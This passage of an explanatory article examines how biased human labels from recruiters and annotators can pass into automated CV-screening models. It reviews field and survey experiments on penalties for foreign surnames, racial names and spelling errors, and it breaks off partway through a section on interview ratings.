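# Annotator bias in automated CV and cover-letter screening

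## How a screening model learns from human judgements of applications

Automated screening uses software to sort job applications before a human reads them, or in place of a human reader. The software compares a CV, and often a cover letter, with the job description and returns a score or a verdict such as "invite" or "reject". Many of these programs are statistical models whose training data consists of earlier applications, each paired with a person's judgement of it. The recorded judgement is called a label, and the person who made it is an annotator, whether a recruiter doing their normal work or someone paid to score CVs.

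Annotators may judge equally good applications differently because of who sent them, for instance by marking down applicants with foreign surnames or unfamiliar phrasing. A model trained to predict their labels can learn to do the same. Whether this matters in practice depends on three things, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another: whether people's judgements are biased, whether a model trained on them inherits the bias, and whether the tools employers now use discriminate.

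It is unclear how many employers screen applications automatically. SHRM, a US association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel between 5 and 23 December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In that sample, 39% reported AI in their HR departments and 27% reported it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI somewhere in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM lists screening and matching CVs among the most common recruiting uses but gives no separate figure for it, so 27% is best read as an upper limit. The survey is also flawed, because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives the sample size as 1,908 in the main text but 1,722 in the methodology.

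In the European Union, 20.0% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. These figures cover firms with ten or more employees, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Polls by job-search companies report much higher use. Resume Genius found that nearly 80% of hiring managers use AI, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, though only 19% said it screens out some candidates under rules set by humans. None of these figures measures how many tools learned from recruiters' labels.

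### From an application to a shortlist

Suppose a firm advertises for a payroll clerk, and an applicant with a Turkish surname sends a CV and a cover letter. The software first turns the text into features, which are numbers the model can use. Older tools look for keywords that the CV shares with the job description, so a feature might be 1 if "payroll" appears and 0 if it doesn't. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) names support vector machines and random forests, two standard classification methods, as typical of this approach. Newer tools often use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An embedding can place "payroll" near "wage administration", a match that a keyword search would miss. It can also carry traces of everything else in the text, including the applicant's languages and phrasing.

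Before the tool can score this applicant, its developers must fit the model to labelled past applications. The model is a formula with weights, which training adjusts until the formula's outputs are as close as possible, on average, to the labels. Training fits patterns in the labels whether or not there was a good reason for them. The weight on "payroll" rises if recruiters invited applicants who mentioned payroll more often than others, and the weight on "Turkish" falls if they invited native speakers of Turkish less often than similar applicants.

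Developers then test the model on labelled examples that they kept out of training. *JobMatchAI* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, with 1,200 candidate–job triples split into 80% for training and 20% for testing. A simple neural network working on embeddings predicted the recorded preferences with 70% accuracy, compared with 30% for a ready-made text-comparison model that had no training on the task. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels, so a model scores higher if it reproduces the annotators' prejudices.

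In the usual arrangement, which *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) sets out formally, the model then gives each CV in the pool a match score from 0 to 100, a rule converts the score into "fit" or "not fit", and the software ranks the CVs from highest to lowest. An employer who can interview ten people takes the top ten. This cut-off makes the effect of a small bias very uneven. If tenth place requires 73 points, a three-point penalty denies an interview to the payroll applicant, who deserves 74, but makes no difference to someone who deserves 90.

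### What the labels record

The easiest labels to obtain are decisions the employer has already made. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) gives past hired and rejected candidates as the standard example of a training set. An interview invitation shows that a recruiter preferred an application to others in the same pool, for a vacancy with its own budget and deadline. A hire also depends on the interview and on whether the applicant accepted the offer. Datasets can mix these events. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for example, uses roughly 10,000 real candidate–job pairs and counts an on-site interview, an offer or a hire as success.

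Recruiters can also judge applications specifically for the model. For *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), two recruiters, one with more than five years' experience and one with about a year, marked which of 64 software engineers they would advance to a technical interview. The researchers tested their system against the senior recruiter's choices. They acknowledge that the design inherits any biases the recruiters had, and that the labels apply only to one position and seniority level. Each label is one person's prediction of how a candidate would do, based only on the written application.

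Paid annotators supply similar opinions in bulk, usually by applying written instructions to CVs. They may know little about the employer, and they never meet the candidates or find out whether their predictions were right.

Later job performance is closer to what an employer wants to know than a judgement of the application is, but performance data usually contain human judgements too. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that stereotypes can bias supervisors' ratings against women and Black employees. Workers who face discrimination or harassment may also leave sooner, so a model trained to maximise length of service can penalise applicants who resemble them. Performance data also suffer from selective labels, meaning that the outcome is known only for the people the employer selected. If recruiters turned away most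 applicants with foreign surnames, the data contain little evidence of how those applicants would have performed.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *AutoScreen-FW* notes that employers usually keep their evaluation criteria confidential, so CVs with evaluation labels are proprietary.

### Label bias, poor targets and noise

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give a formal definition of label bias. Let $Y$ be the observed label, such as "invite", and let $Y^*$ be the quality that the label should record, such as being able to do the job. Let $G$ be the applicant's group. The labels are biased with respect to $Y^*$ if, for some group $g_0$,

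$$P(Y = Y^* \mid G = g_0) \neq P(Y = Y^* \mid G \neq g_0).$$

This means the label is right more often for one group than for the other. The definition depends on what $Y^*$ is, so, as Li and colleagues stress, the data alone cannot settle whether labels are biased. An accurate record of who was invited becomes a biased label only when someone treats it as a measure of ability.

The formula ignores the direction of errors, which is a limitation in hiring. Suppose there are 100 applicants with domestic surnames and 100 with foreign surnames, and 50 in each group can do the job. Recruiters invite all 50 capable domestic applicants and 10 who are not capable. They invite 40 of the capable foreign applicants and nobody else from that group. The label is right for 90% of each group, so the two sides of the formula are equal, yet one group gets 60 invitations and the other 40. The difference appears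 in the signed gap, which is the average of $Y - Y^*$, counting "invite" and "capable" as 1. It is +0.10 for the first group and −0.10 for the second. The argument about annotators and surnames concerns this signed gap.

Labels can be wrong for one group in several ways. In human labelling bias, people assess $Y^*$ and their assessments systematically disfavour a group, as when recruiters mark down a surname. A construct gap is a poor choice of target. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a US healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs to stand for their medical needs. Black patients had often incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. This could happen without any annotator misjudging a patient. Li and colleagues also describe label measurement bias, in which the target is right but the instrument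 errs more for one group, as pulse oximeters do for patients with darker skin.

Hiring data often combines a badly chosen target with biased human judgements. For example, a model trained on past promotions learns from a doubtful measure of skill, and the managers who decided those promotions may have been biased. The two problems need different remedies, because training annotators to be fairer does not fix a badly chosen target, and a better target does little good if the people who measure it are prejudiced.

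Noise is inconsistency that favours no group, and it can be considerable. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three annotators labelled the same 61 job–candidate pairs as "match" or "not match", and all three agreed on only 25. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.167. A model trained on any one annotator's labels would learn a good deal of that annotator's personal taste.

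Averaging over more annotators reduces noise because independent errors tend to cancel out, but it does not remove a prejudice that the annotators share. Li and colleagues make this point about the standard methods for combining labels, which often assume random errors. High agreement does not show that labels are fair, since annotators who all mark down the same surnames will agree closely. Gathering more labels does not remove the bias either, and can even make it worse.

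### Why removing the name does not clean the label

If annotators saw the name on a CV, deleting it before the CV reaches the model does not remove its effect on their labels. The model will learn to use whatever else in the text predicts those labels. Features that reveal group membership without naming it are called proxies. Fabris and colleagues mention spoken languages, which can correlate strongly with a migration background, and a club or a turn of phrase can work in the same way. Costa and colleagues recount that Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

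A simple model shows how much of the bias gets through. Suppose that annotators score applications out of 100, and that they judge everyone accurately except that they take $d$ points off for a foreign surname. Write $G = 1$ for applicants with such a surname and $G = 0$ for the rest, so that $Y = Y^* - dG$. A well-fitted model that sees only the remaining features $x$ will predict the average label of applications with those features:

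$$E[Y \mid x] = E[Y^* \mid x] - d \cdot P(G = 1 \mid x).$$

The remaining penalty is the original penalty multiplied by the probability, given the rest of the CV, that the applicant has a foreign surname. Suppose the original penalty is $d = 10$ points. If a CV lists Turkish as a native language and a school in Ankara, that probability might be 0.9, and the applicant loses 9 points. If a CV has no such hints, the probability might be 0.05, and the applicant loses half a point. An applicant with a domestic surname who grew up in Ankara also loses 9 points.

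The same equation shows that deletion works if nothing left in the CV gives any clue to the surname. The probability is then the same for everyone, so all scores fall equally and the ranking does not change. CVs rarely meet this condition. Hiding names from annotators before they judge the applications stops the surname from affecting the labels, though annotators may still react to proxies.

### Language models that were never trained to hire

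Employers can now skip the training stage described above by giving a general-purpose language model the job description and the CV and asking it to rate the match. Such a model learned mainly by predicting the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and then from people's ratings of which of its answers they preferred. It may never have been trained on hiring labels, such as recruiters' past decisions, but it can still pick up human prejudice from what people have written about one another and from the raters' preferences.

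*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* compares a purpose-built scorer called Match Score with general language models, using the same CVs for all of them, with names and other personal details removed. It measures every system's accuracy against hiring outcomes, so past human decisions can affect how a prompted model is judged even if they had no part in its training.

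Annotators' judgements can also influence a language model if a developer trains it further on an employer's past decisions or gives it recruiter-evaluated CVs as examples in the prompt. Without either step, a finding that the model favours some surnames is evidence about that model, but it does not show that biased hiring labels were the cause.

### Measuring a difference between groups

Research on hiring often uses two statistics. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two groups in the share of applications that get a positive reply. The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer invites 60 of 200 applicants with domestic surnames and 21 of 100 with foreign surnames, the rates are 30% and 21%, so the gap is 9 percentage points and the ratio is 0.70.

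The difference and the ratio between two groups' selection rates can give different impressions of the same data. Fabris and colleagues point out that the difference can look trivial when few people are selected. If the rates are 2% and 1%, the difference is one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5, so applicants in the second group are half as likely to be selected.

US regulators have used the ratio since 1978 in the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). If the surnames in the example marked ethnic groups, the ratio of 0.70 would be below the 0.80 threshold.

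The rule is a rough guide. Smaller differences can count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers. If an employer invites 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 2 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more invitation to the second group would make the rates equal.

The rule's legal future is in doubt. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), while noting that they were still in effect. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reports that the EEOC has proposed rescinding them, though the experts Maurer consulted advise employers to keep checking for adverse impact. The ratio remains a useful statistic whatever happens to the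 rule.

Neither statistic identifies a cause. Real applicants with foreign and domestic surnames may differ in experience, qualifications or the jobs they apply for, and any of these could produce a gap. A researcher can attribute the gap to the surname only by keeping the rest of the application the same.

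## Field experiments on how employers respond to foreign surnames

In a correspondence experiment, researchers write fictitious CVs, assign names to them at random, send them to employers with real vacancies and count the positive replies, usually invitations to interview or requests for more information. Because the applications are invented, researchers can keep everything except the name the same. British researchers devised the first field experiments of this kind in the 1960s, and others have since used the design to test language models.

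### Why random names identify discrimination

Chance decides which CV gets which name, so strong and weak CVs are spread evenly across the names, apart from luck that shrinks as the sample grows. As before, let $Y$ be 1 for a positive reply and $G$ be 1 for a foreign surname. Random assignment makes the average quality $Y^*$ the same for both groups, so it cancels out:

$$E[Y \mid G=0] - E[Y \mid G=1] = E[Y - Y^* \mid G=0] - E[Y - Y^* \mid G=1].$$

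The callback gap equals the difference between the two groups' signed gaps, so the experiment measures label bias without requiring a measure of quality. However, it cannot show whether employers are too generous to one group or too harsh on the other.

Some researchers send each employer two near-identical CVs with different names. Others have sent actors to interviews, but the actors know the purpose of the experiment, which may affect how they behave. Written applications largely avoid this problem.

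### Black and white names in the United States

The best-known experiment concerns race rather than foreign origin. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They chose first names that Massachusetts birth certificates showed were far more common among either Black or white babies, and dropped those that people in Chicago did not readily associate with the expected race. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker CVs, and each pair had one Black name and one white name.

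CVs with white names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and CVs with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. The researchers estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials also seemed to help white applicants more. Stronger CVs raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

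*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger experiment, which sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company in different counties. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names, which implies a selection-rate ratio of about 0.92. The gap in points is two-thirds of the gap in the 2004 study, but the ratio is much closer to equality because these employers contacted a far larger share of applicants.

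The experiment by Kline and colleagues was large enough to compare companies. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between firms, nearly as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, with about one expected to be a false positive. A model trained on one company's decisions would learn that company's gap, which could be close to zero or several times the average.

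### Foreign surnames across countries

Most experiments on foreign surnames are European, and meta-analyses combine their results. *Ethnic Discrimination in Hiring Decisions* (Zschirnt and Ruedin, 2016) covers 738 tests from 43 studies conducted in 18 countries between 1990 and 2015. The pooled odds ratio was 0.51, so minority applicants' odds of an invitation were about half those of equally qualified majority applicants. The difference in invitation rates is slightly smaller. If 20% of majority applicants are invited, an odds ratio of 0.51 implies that about 11% of minority applicants are. Overall, minority applicants had to send about three applications for every two from majority applicants to get the same number of invitations.

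*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021; final version 2023) gathers 306 experiments with over 900,000 applications, covering ten grounds of discrimination, including ethnicity and age. Its pooled estimate is that ethnic minorities receive 29% fewer positive replies (a ratio of 0.71), according to IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*. The reduction was 41% for Middle Eastern and North African applicants and about 19% for those from northern and western Europe.

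These averages may be too high. Zschirnt and Ruedin point out that researchers often test the groups they suspect employers of rejecting. Small studies are also more likely to be published if they find a large effect. Lippens (2025), in *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, corrected for this in a reanalysis of experiments with over 1.4 million applications. About 1,300 of its 3,418 estimates concern race, ethnicity or national origin, and the rest cover grounds such as age and disability. The table gives the change in positive replies relative to the majority, first uncorrected, then corrected for small-study bias, and finally also adjusted for features such as applicants' education, occupation and region.

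| Origin suggested by the application | Uncorrected | Corrected for small-study bias | Also adjusted for study features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern or North African | −41% | −37% | −32% |
| Asian | −34% | −27% | −7% |
| European, North American or white minority | −29% | −19% | −13% |
| Black | −25% | −17% | −11% |
| Turkish | −24% | −19% | no estimate |

The penalty for Middle Eastern and North African names remains after both corrections, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 39% in the last column. The penalty for Asian names nearly disappears, and its interval just reaches zero. About three-quarters of the estimates for Black applicants come from North America, while other groups appear mostly in European experiments, so the groups can't be reliably ranked from these rows.

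The gap in callbacks between white natives and non-white minorities varies a good deal by country. *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (Quillian, Heath and colleagues, 2019) pooled 97 field experiments with about 200,000 applications in nine countries. White natives received roughly 65% to 100% more callbacks than non-white minorities in France and Sweden, but only 20% to 40% more in Germany, Norway and the United States. A screening model trained on French recruiters' decisions would probably start with a larger gap than one trained on German decisions. The ranking applies only to hiring, and Quillian and colleagues note that Germany does not do especially well in experiments on housing.

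Being born and educated locally clearly does not remove the hiring penalty for children of immigrants, but it may reduce it somewhat. Zschirnt and Ruedin found that, on average, majority applicants were called back 1.93 times as often as first-generation immigrants and 1.71 times as often as the second generation. The difference between these two ratios was not statistically significant, although a regression that controlled for other features did find a smaller penalty for the second generation. Quillian and colleagues found no significant effect of foreign birth or foreign qualifications, but only two of their studies used foreign qualifications.

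In the same analysis, white immigrants did better than non-white minorities and often did little worse than white natives. This suggests that employers respond more to the particular origin a surname brings to mind than to foreignness itself.

### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists usually explain such gaps in one of two ways. In taste-based discrimination, employers prefer not to hire people from a group, or expect colleagues or customers to object to them, whatever the applicant's qualifications. In statistical discrimination, employers lack information about the individual and rely instead on a belief about the group, for example that people with foreign surnames speak the local language poorly. The belief may be wrong. Even if it is right on average, employers who act on it penalise fluent applicants for other people's lack of fluency.

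The theories differ on whether more information about applicants should reduce discrimination. If employers use surnames to guess at what an application leaves out, as in the statistical account, a fuller application should shrink the callback gap. German-speaking countries offer a rough test, because applicants there customarily attach school reports, diplomas and references. Zschirnt and Ruedin found that majority applicants in these countries received 1.43 callbacks for every one that minority applicants received, compared with 1.83 elsewhere. This supports the statistical account, though the countries differ in other ways and the remaining gap is large.

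Employers treat first- and second-generation applicants similarly, which suggests taste-based discrimination. Local schooling on a CV should settle most doubts about language and qualifications, yet the penalty persists. Statistical discrimination alone also does not easily explain Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that better credentials did little for Black applicants. But they found much the same gap across occupations and industries, which a theory based on customers' prejudices would not predict, and concluded that existing models explain their results poorly. Kline and colleagues, however, found larger gaps in sectors whose jobs involve more social interaction.

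In *Understanding ethnic hiring discrimination*, Lippens, Dalle and colleagues (2023) used 1,780 applications in Belgium to test 14 predictions from the taste-based and statistical theories of discrimination together. Discrimination was lower in large organisations, as the statistical theory predicts if formal recruitment procedures give employers better information. However, large organisations may also discriminate less because they make recruiters follow rules. There was partial evidence that discrimination was higher in jobs with much contact between colleagues, which fits the taste-based theory.

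A comparison with housing weakly supports taste-based discrimination as an explanation. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, found that the ethnic gap in positive replies was about 15% larger in hiring than in renting. They suggest that prejudice matters more in hiring because employment involves closer contact. However, jobs and flats differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

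The state of the economy can also help distinguish taste-based from statistical discrimination. Employers can replace the good applicants they reject more easily when many people are looking for work, so taste-based discrimination should rise with unemployment. The statistical theory could predict a change in either direction. Lippens found that discrimination against ethnic minorities rose with unemployment in Western Europe but not in North America. The two earlier meta-analyses that looked for a link with unemployment found none. If the European result holds, hiring decisions made in a recession would be more biased as training labels than those made in a boom.

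Employers' preferences and their guesses about applicants probably both affect how they respond to foreign surnames, but these experiments don't observe motives. A model trained on the decisions receives the same lower label in either case. The distinction matters more for remedies, because better information about applicants can correct a mistaken guess but will not change an employer's preferences.

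### Turning callbacks into labels

Suppose a developer builds a training set from decisions like those in the 2004 experiment, using 1,000 CVs with white names and 1,000 equally good CVs with Black names. Each CV is labelled 1 if the employer called back and 0 otherwise. At callback rates of 9.65% and 6.45%, about 97 CVs with white names and 65 with Black names would be labelled 1. The CVs with Black names would have 32 fewer positive labels, or a third fewer than the CVs with white names.

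A developer could easily miss this. About 92% of the labels are 0, so a model that rejects everyone agrees with about 92% of them. Giving the second group its missing 32 callbacks would change only 1.6% of the labels.

The gap can still have a large effect on a ranking. A well-fitted model trained with the names included would give every white-named CV a 9.65% chance of a callback and every Black-named CV a 6.45% chance. Since the CVs are otherwise equal, all 1,000 white-named applicants would rank above all the Black-named applicants, and a shortlist of 100 would include no Black-named applicants. Real CVs differ in quality, so the effect on a real shortlist would be smaller.

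Deleting the names before training would solve the problem in this artificial dataset, because the names were assigned at random and the CVs contain no proxies for them. Real applications do contain proxies, which is why some employers hide identifying details before recruiters make their decisions.

Some foreign surnames would produce a similar or larger gap. If the majority group again had 97 positive labels, and Middle Eastern and North African applicants faced the 32% to 41% penalty that Lippens reports, the other 1,000 CVs would have between 57 and 66 positive labels.

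### Limits of the evidence

Employers may associate a name with a social class as well as an ethnicity, assign it to the wrong group, or not notice it. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for class by comparing each first name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship. Their check does not cover foreign surnames in other countries. In a training set, though, a penalty for supposed class lowers the labels just as a penalty for ethnicity would.

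The experiments cover advertised jobs that accept written applications, mostly in Europe and North America. They usually end at the employer's first reply, so they provide little evidence about job offers or pay. A human may not always have made the decision, either. Kline and colleagues applied through company websites, some of which may have used screening software. The gaps in reply rates varied little between the outside suppliers that ran those websites, and the researchers take this as a sign that algorithms did not cause the differences between firms.

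Individual vacancies also differ from the average. In the 2004 experiment, employers called back none of the fictitious applicants for 1,103 of 1,323 advertisements. Of the other 220, employers favoured white names in 111 cases, Black names in 46 and treated the two equally in 63. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because each employer saw at most four of the CVs. A small set of labels from one recruiter could therefore show no gap, or the opposite gap, even if recruiters as a whole favour white names.

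An employer who offers a callback may have to work with the person hired, but a paid annotator who scores applications for a model will not. A wish to avoid contact with a group should therefore influence annotators less than employers, but a belief that people with foreign surnames write or speak poorly could influence them just as much.

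## Experiments on people who rate applications and interviews

Factorial surveys put recruiters in conditions similar to those of paid annotators. Researchers write short descriptions of invented applicants, vary several traits at random and ask recruiters to score each applicant. The random variation lets researchers estimate how many points each trait adds or removes. The scores closely resemble the labels a developer would pay for, and the recruiters, like annotators, know they will never meet the applicants.

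### Scores for migrants and natives

*Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context* (Buttler, Imdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 2,506 recruiters in Germany, Norway, Poland and Romania. Each recruiter assessed about six applicants for a medium-skilled job, such as office clerk or bookkeeping clerk. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to invite each applicant to an interview and how likely the applicant was to get the job. The survey covers 15,036 evaluations.

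The applicants were natives, Ukrainians or members of a second migrant group: Syrians in Germany and Norway, Belarusians in Poland and Nepalis in Romania. The descriptions also varied in the applicant's gender, family situation, place of study, command of the local language, type of work experience and whether an employee had recommended them. Every applicant had a work permit and two years' experience in the country, so paperwork gave recruiters no reason to prefer natives.

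Buttler, Bjørnshagen and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Context of Ethnic Discrimination*, used the same survey to estimate the effect of migrant background, based on 1,752 recruiters who passed quality checks and gave complete answers. With language level, place of study and the other traits held constant, Ukrainians' hiring scores were 14% lower than natives', and the second group's were more than 17% lower. (These percentages are unconverted estimates from a model of the logarithm of the scores, and the exact differences are about 13% and 16%.) An application that would earn a native 7 points would earn a migrant about 6. Nationality affected the scores more than any other trait, although recruiters also marked down foreign degrees and a weaker command of the local language.

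The penalty was larger in organisations where one person recruited alone, by roughly a further 10% for Ukrainians and 8% for the second group. This is a reason to worry about datasets in which a single person labels each CV, but the study did not randomly assign recruiters to work alone, and such organisations may differ in other ways. Formal recruitment procedures made no measurable difference. The number of sources an organisation used to learn about applicants also made no measurable difference, which fits poorly with the theory that employers discriminate because they lack information.

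These recruiters were told the applicant's nationality and mother tongue. A surname is a vaguer cue, so annotators might react to it less. But an openly stated nationality may alert recruiters to the survey's purpose and make them more careful. The 2025 analysis checked for this by identifying recruiters who described themselves as implausibly virtuous, and found that the penalty they gave was no smaller.

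Researchers disagree about how well factorial surveys predict what employers do, because the scores respondents give have no consequences. This objection matters less for annotation, since a paid annotator's scores rarely have consequences for the annotator either.

### What a spelling mistake costs

Annotators also react to how an application is written. For *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023) asked 445 recruiters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to judge three invented graduates each. The CVs contained zero, two or five spelling errors, and the jobs ranged from production worker to air traffic controller. Recruiters rated the likelihood of an interview invitation from 0 to 10. Two errors lowered the rating by 0.73 points, which cancelled the benefit of listing volunteer work, and five lowered it by 1.85.

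The penalty may be smaller among annotators in general, because Sterkens and colleagues kept only recruiters who said afterwards that the applicants had differed in how carefully they used language. This excluded anyone who overlooked the errors.

The recruiters also rated each applicant's apparent qualities, so the researchers could estimate how much these impressions contributed to the penalty for errors. Perceptions of lower mental ability accounted for 32% of the penalty, lower conscientiousness for 12% and weaker interpersonal skills for 9%. The rest is unexplained.

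Errors have similar effects when applications include a cover letter. Sterkens and colleagues summarise a French experiment by Martin-Lacroux and Lacroux (2017), in which 536 recruiters judged CVs and cover letters for a job in a bank. The recruiters rejected applications with spelling errors most often, but only those who spelled well themselves penalised the errors. Two annotators who follow the same instructions could therefore produce quite different labels. In a smaller study by Martin-Lacroux, 20 recruiters thought aloud as they read and attributed spelling errors partly to the applicant's culture. If annotators do the same, a misspelling can act as a proxy for origin even when the name is hidden.

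It is unclear whether raters penalize an applicant with a foreign surname more for the same error. Every applicant in the Flemish experiment had a typically Flemish name. Sterkens and colleagues cite one US experiment on race, by Shore, Tashchian and Forrester (2021), in which 164 people with hiring experience each rated one online profile. Among profiles with eight errors, non-white applicants received lower salary offers than white applicants.

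That comparison alone does not show that the errors hurt non-white applicants more, because they might also have received lower offers without errors. Suppose that errors reduce a domestic applicant's score from 8 to 6 and a foreign-named applicant's from 7 to 5. The second applicant scores lower with or without errors, but both lose two points. To show an extra penalty, an experiment must compare the drop in one group with the drop in the other. The Flemish experiment did this for gender and found that five errors lowered women's scores by about 0.7 points more than men's, though the difference was only marginally significant ($p = 0.06$).

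These experiments all concern spelling. They do not measure how human raters respond to a cover letter that is spelled correctly but unidiomatic, for example because the writer has translated a polite phrase literally.

*Finding the Magic Sauce* (Lashkari and Cheng, 2023) reports interviews with ten recruiters in the high-tech industry, which give some idea of how unfamiliar writing might affect them. One admitted to being a stickler about spelling. Another could pick out loners and team players from Canadian or French CVs but found it "much harder to make that difference" with an Indian one. A third disliked CVs with too much technical detail, while a fourth pointed out that people in some cultures learn to write as much as possible. A recruiter who doesn't know this could mistake the extra detail for poor judgement. The study cannot show how common these reactions are, because it had only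 ten participants and some were the researchers' own contacts.

### When language skill is a fair criterion

Scoring language skill is fair if the job requires it and the application measures it equally well for everyone. Recruiters do not seem to score it only in such cases. In the Flemish experiment, two spelling errors lowered ratings by about the same amount whether or not the job involved much writing. Five errors lowered ratings by about half a point more in jobs with high writing demands, but this difference was again only marginally significant.

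Recruiters apparently treat spelling mainly as a clue to other qualities, such as intelligence. Spelling is a weaker clue for people writing in a second language, who may make errors that they wouldn't make in their first. An annotator who deducts the same number of points for the same errors can therefore still produce biased labels. Suppose that spelling is irrelevant to a job, and that 30% of applicants with foreign surnames and 10% of the others send CVs with five errors. If each such CV loses 1.85 points, the average loss is 0.56 points in the first group and 0.19 in the second, a gap of 0.37 points even though the annotator ignored the surnames.

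The quality of an application's writing also depends on whether the applicant had help. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), researchers randomly offered some jobseekers software that suggested corrections to their CVs. Those who received the offer wrote better CVs and were more likely to find work. The corrections may have helped employers see applicants' existing skills, but they did not add new ones. When annotators give higher ratings for clean prose, their labels therefore partly reflect which applicants had access to such help.

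Annotators may also guess at an applicant's language skills from the name. In *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?*, Oreopoulos (2011) sent thousands of invented CVs to employers in Toronto and Montreal. CVs with English names received 39% more callbacks than those with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names, even when the CVs listed only Canadian education and experience. Oreopoulos then asked recruiters to explain the results. Only 29 of the 300 employers contacted replied, but nearly all of them said that employers often take a foreign name, education or experience as a sign of weak language skills.

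This explanation does not fit the callback data well. The gap was about as large in jobs that require little speaking and writing, such as computer programming, as in jobs that require a lot. Applicants with Greek names fared almost as badly as those with Asian names, although an applicant with a Greek name and a Canadian education was probably born in Canada. Applicants with an English first name and a Chinese surname, such as Michelle Wang, did not do significantly better than those with fully Chinese names.

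Listing fluency in English, French and another language raised callbacks by 5.8 percentage points for applicants with foreign degrees and Canadian experience, which closed most of their gap with English-named applicants. For foreign-named applicants with Canadian degrees, the increase was only 0.7 points and could be due to chance. The claim in the paper's abstract that listing fluency did not reduce discrimination is therefore too simple. Employers' concerns about language may explain part of the penalty for applicants educated abroad, but not the penalty for foreign-named applicants educated in Canada.

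If annotators make the same guess, a "communication skills" label may largely record their reaction to the surname. This is more likely when the instructions require a communication score but provide no way to measure communication.

### Guessing what the employer wants

Recruiters often screen applications for someone else, so their labels partly reflect a prediction about that person. In *Delegation in Hiring*, Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) hired 54 US recruiters to each judge 16 invented applications for a software engineering job. They randomly varied the applicants' race, gender, university and previous employer, as well as the biography of the manager who would supposedly interview them. The recruiters decided whom to call back and estimated each applicant's chances of accepting an interview, passing it and accepting a job offer.

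The recruiters gave about two-thirds of the weight to how they expected the employer to react and one-third to how they expected the applicant to react. If a recruiter thought one applicant was 10 percentage points more likely than another to pass the interview, that applicant's chance of a callback was about 16 points higher. If the recruiter thought the applicant was 10 points more likely to accept an interview, the chance of a callback was only 5 points higher. A rejection in such data can therefore mean that the recruiter doubted the applicant's ability, expected the manager to object or thought the applicant would decline.

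Recruiters may also exaggerate employers' preferences. Cowgill and Perkowski surveyed about 250 managers of software engineers and compared their choices with the recruiters'. The managers were 5 percentage points more likely to interview graduates of elite universities than other applicants, whereas the recruiters were 21 points more likely. The researchers suggest that recruiters choose candidates who will impress the client, because the recruiters' future work depends on their reputation. A model trained on the recruiters' labels would learn a much stronger preference for elite universities than the managers have.

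The recruiters did not penalise Black or female names. The experiment did not include foreign surnames, but it shows how an unprejudiced annotator could still produce labels biased against them. A recruiter who expects a client to turn down applicants with foreign surnames has a reason to reject them first.

Asking annotators "Would you invite this person?" encourages them to predict what the employer will do, while "Can this person do the job?" calls for their own assessment. Recruiters in the factorial survey rated how likely the applicant was to be hired given the organisation's needs, so the nationality penalty may reflect both their own views and what they expected of their colleagues.

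The labels in the US experiment were also very noisy. When two recruiters judged the same applications for the same manager, the correlation between their callback decisions was only about 0.08.

### Agreement and shared bias

Developers can reduce this kind of noise by averaging several people's scores. The Educational Testing Service, a US organisation that designs and marks tests, used averaged scores to study bias in ratings of video interviews. In *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019) used recordings of 260 people who had each answered eight questions for an imaginary entry-level office job. They kept 1,887 responses after removing recordings with poor sound or lighting.

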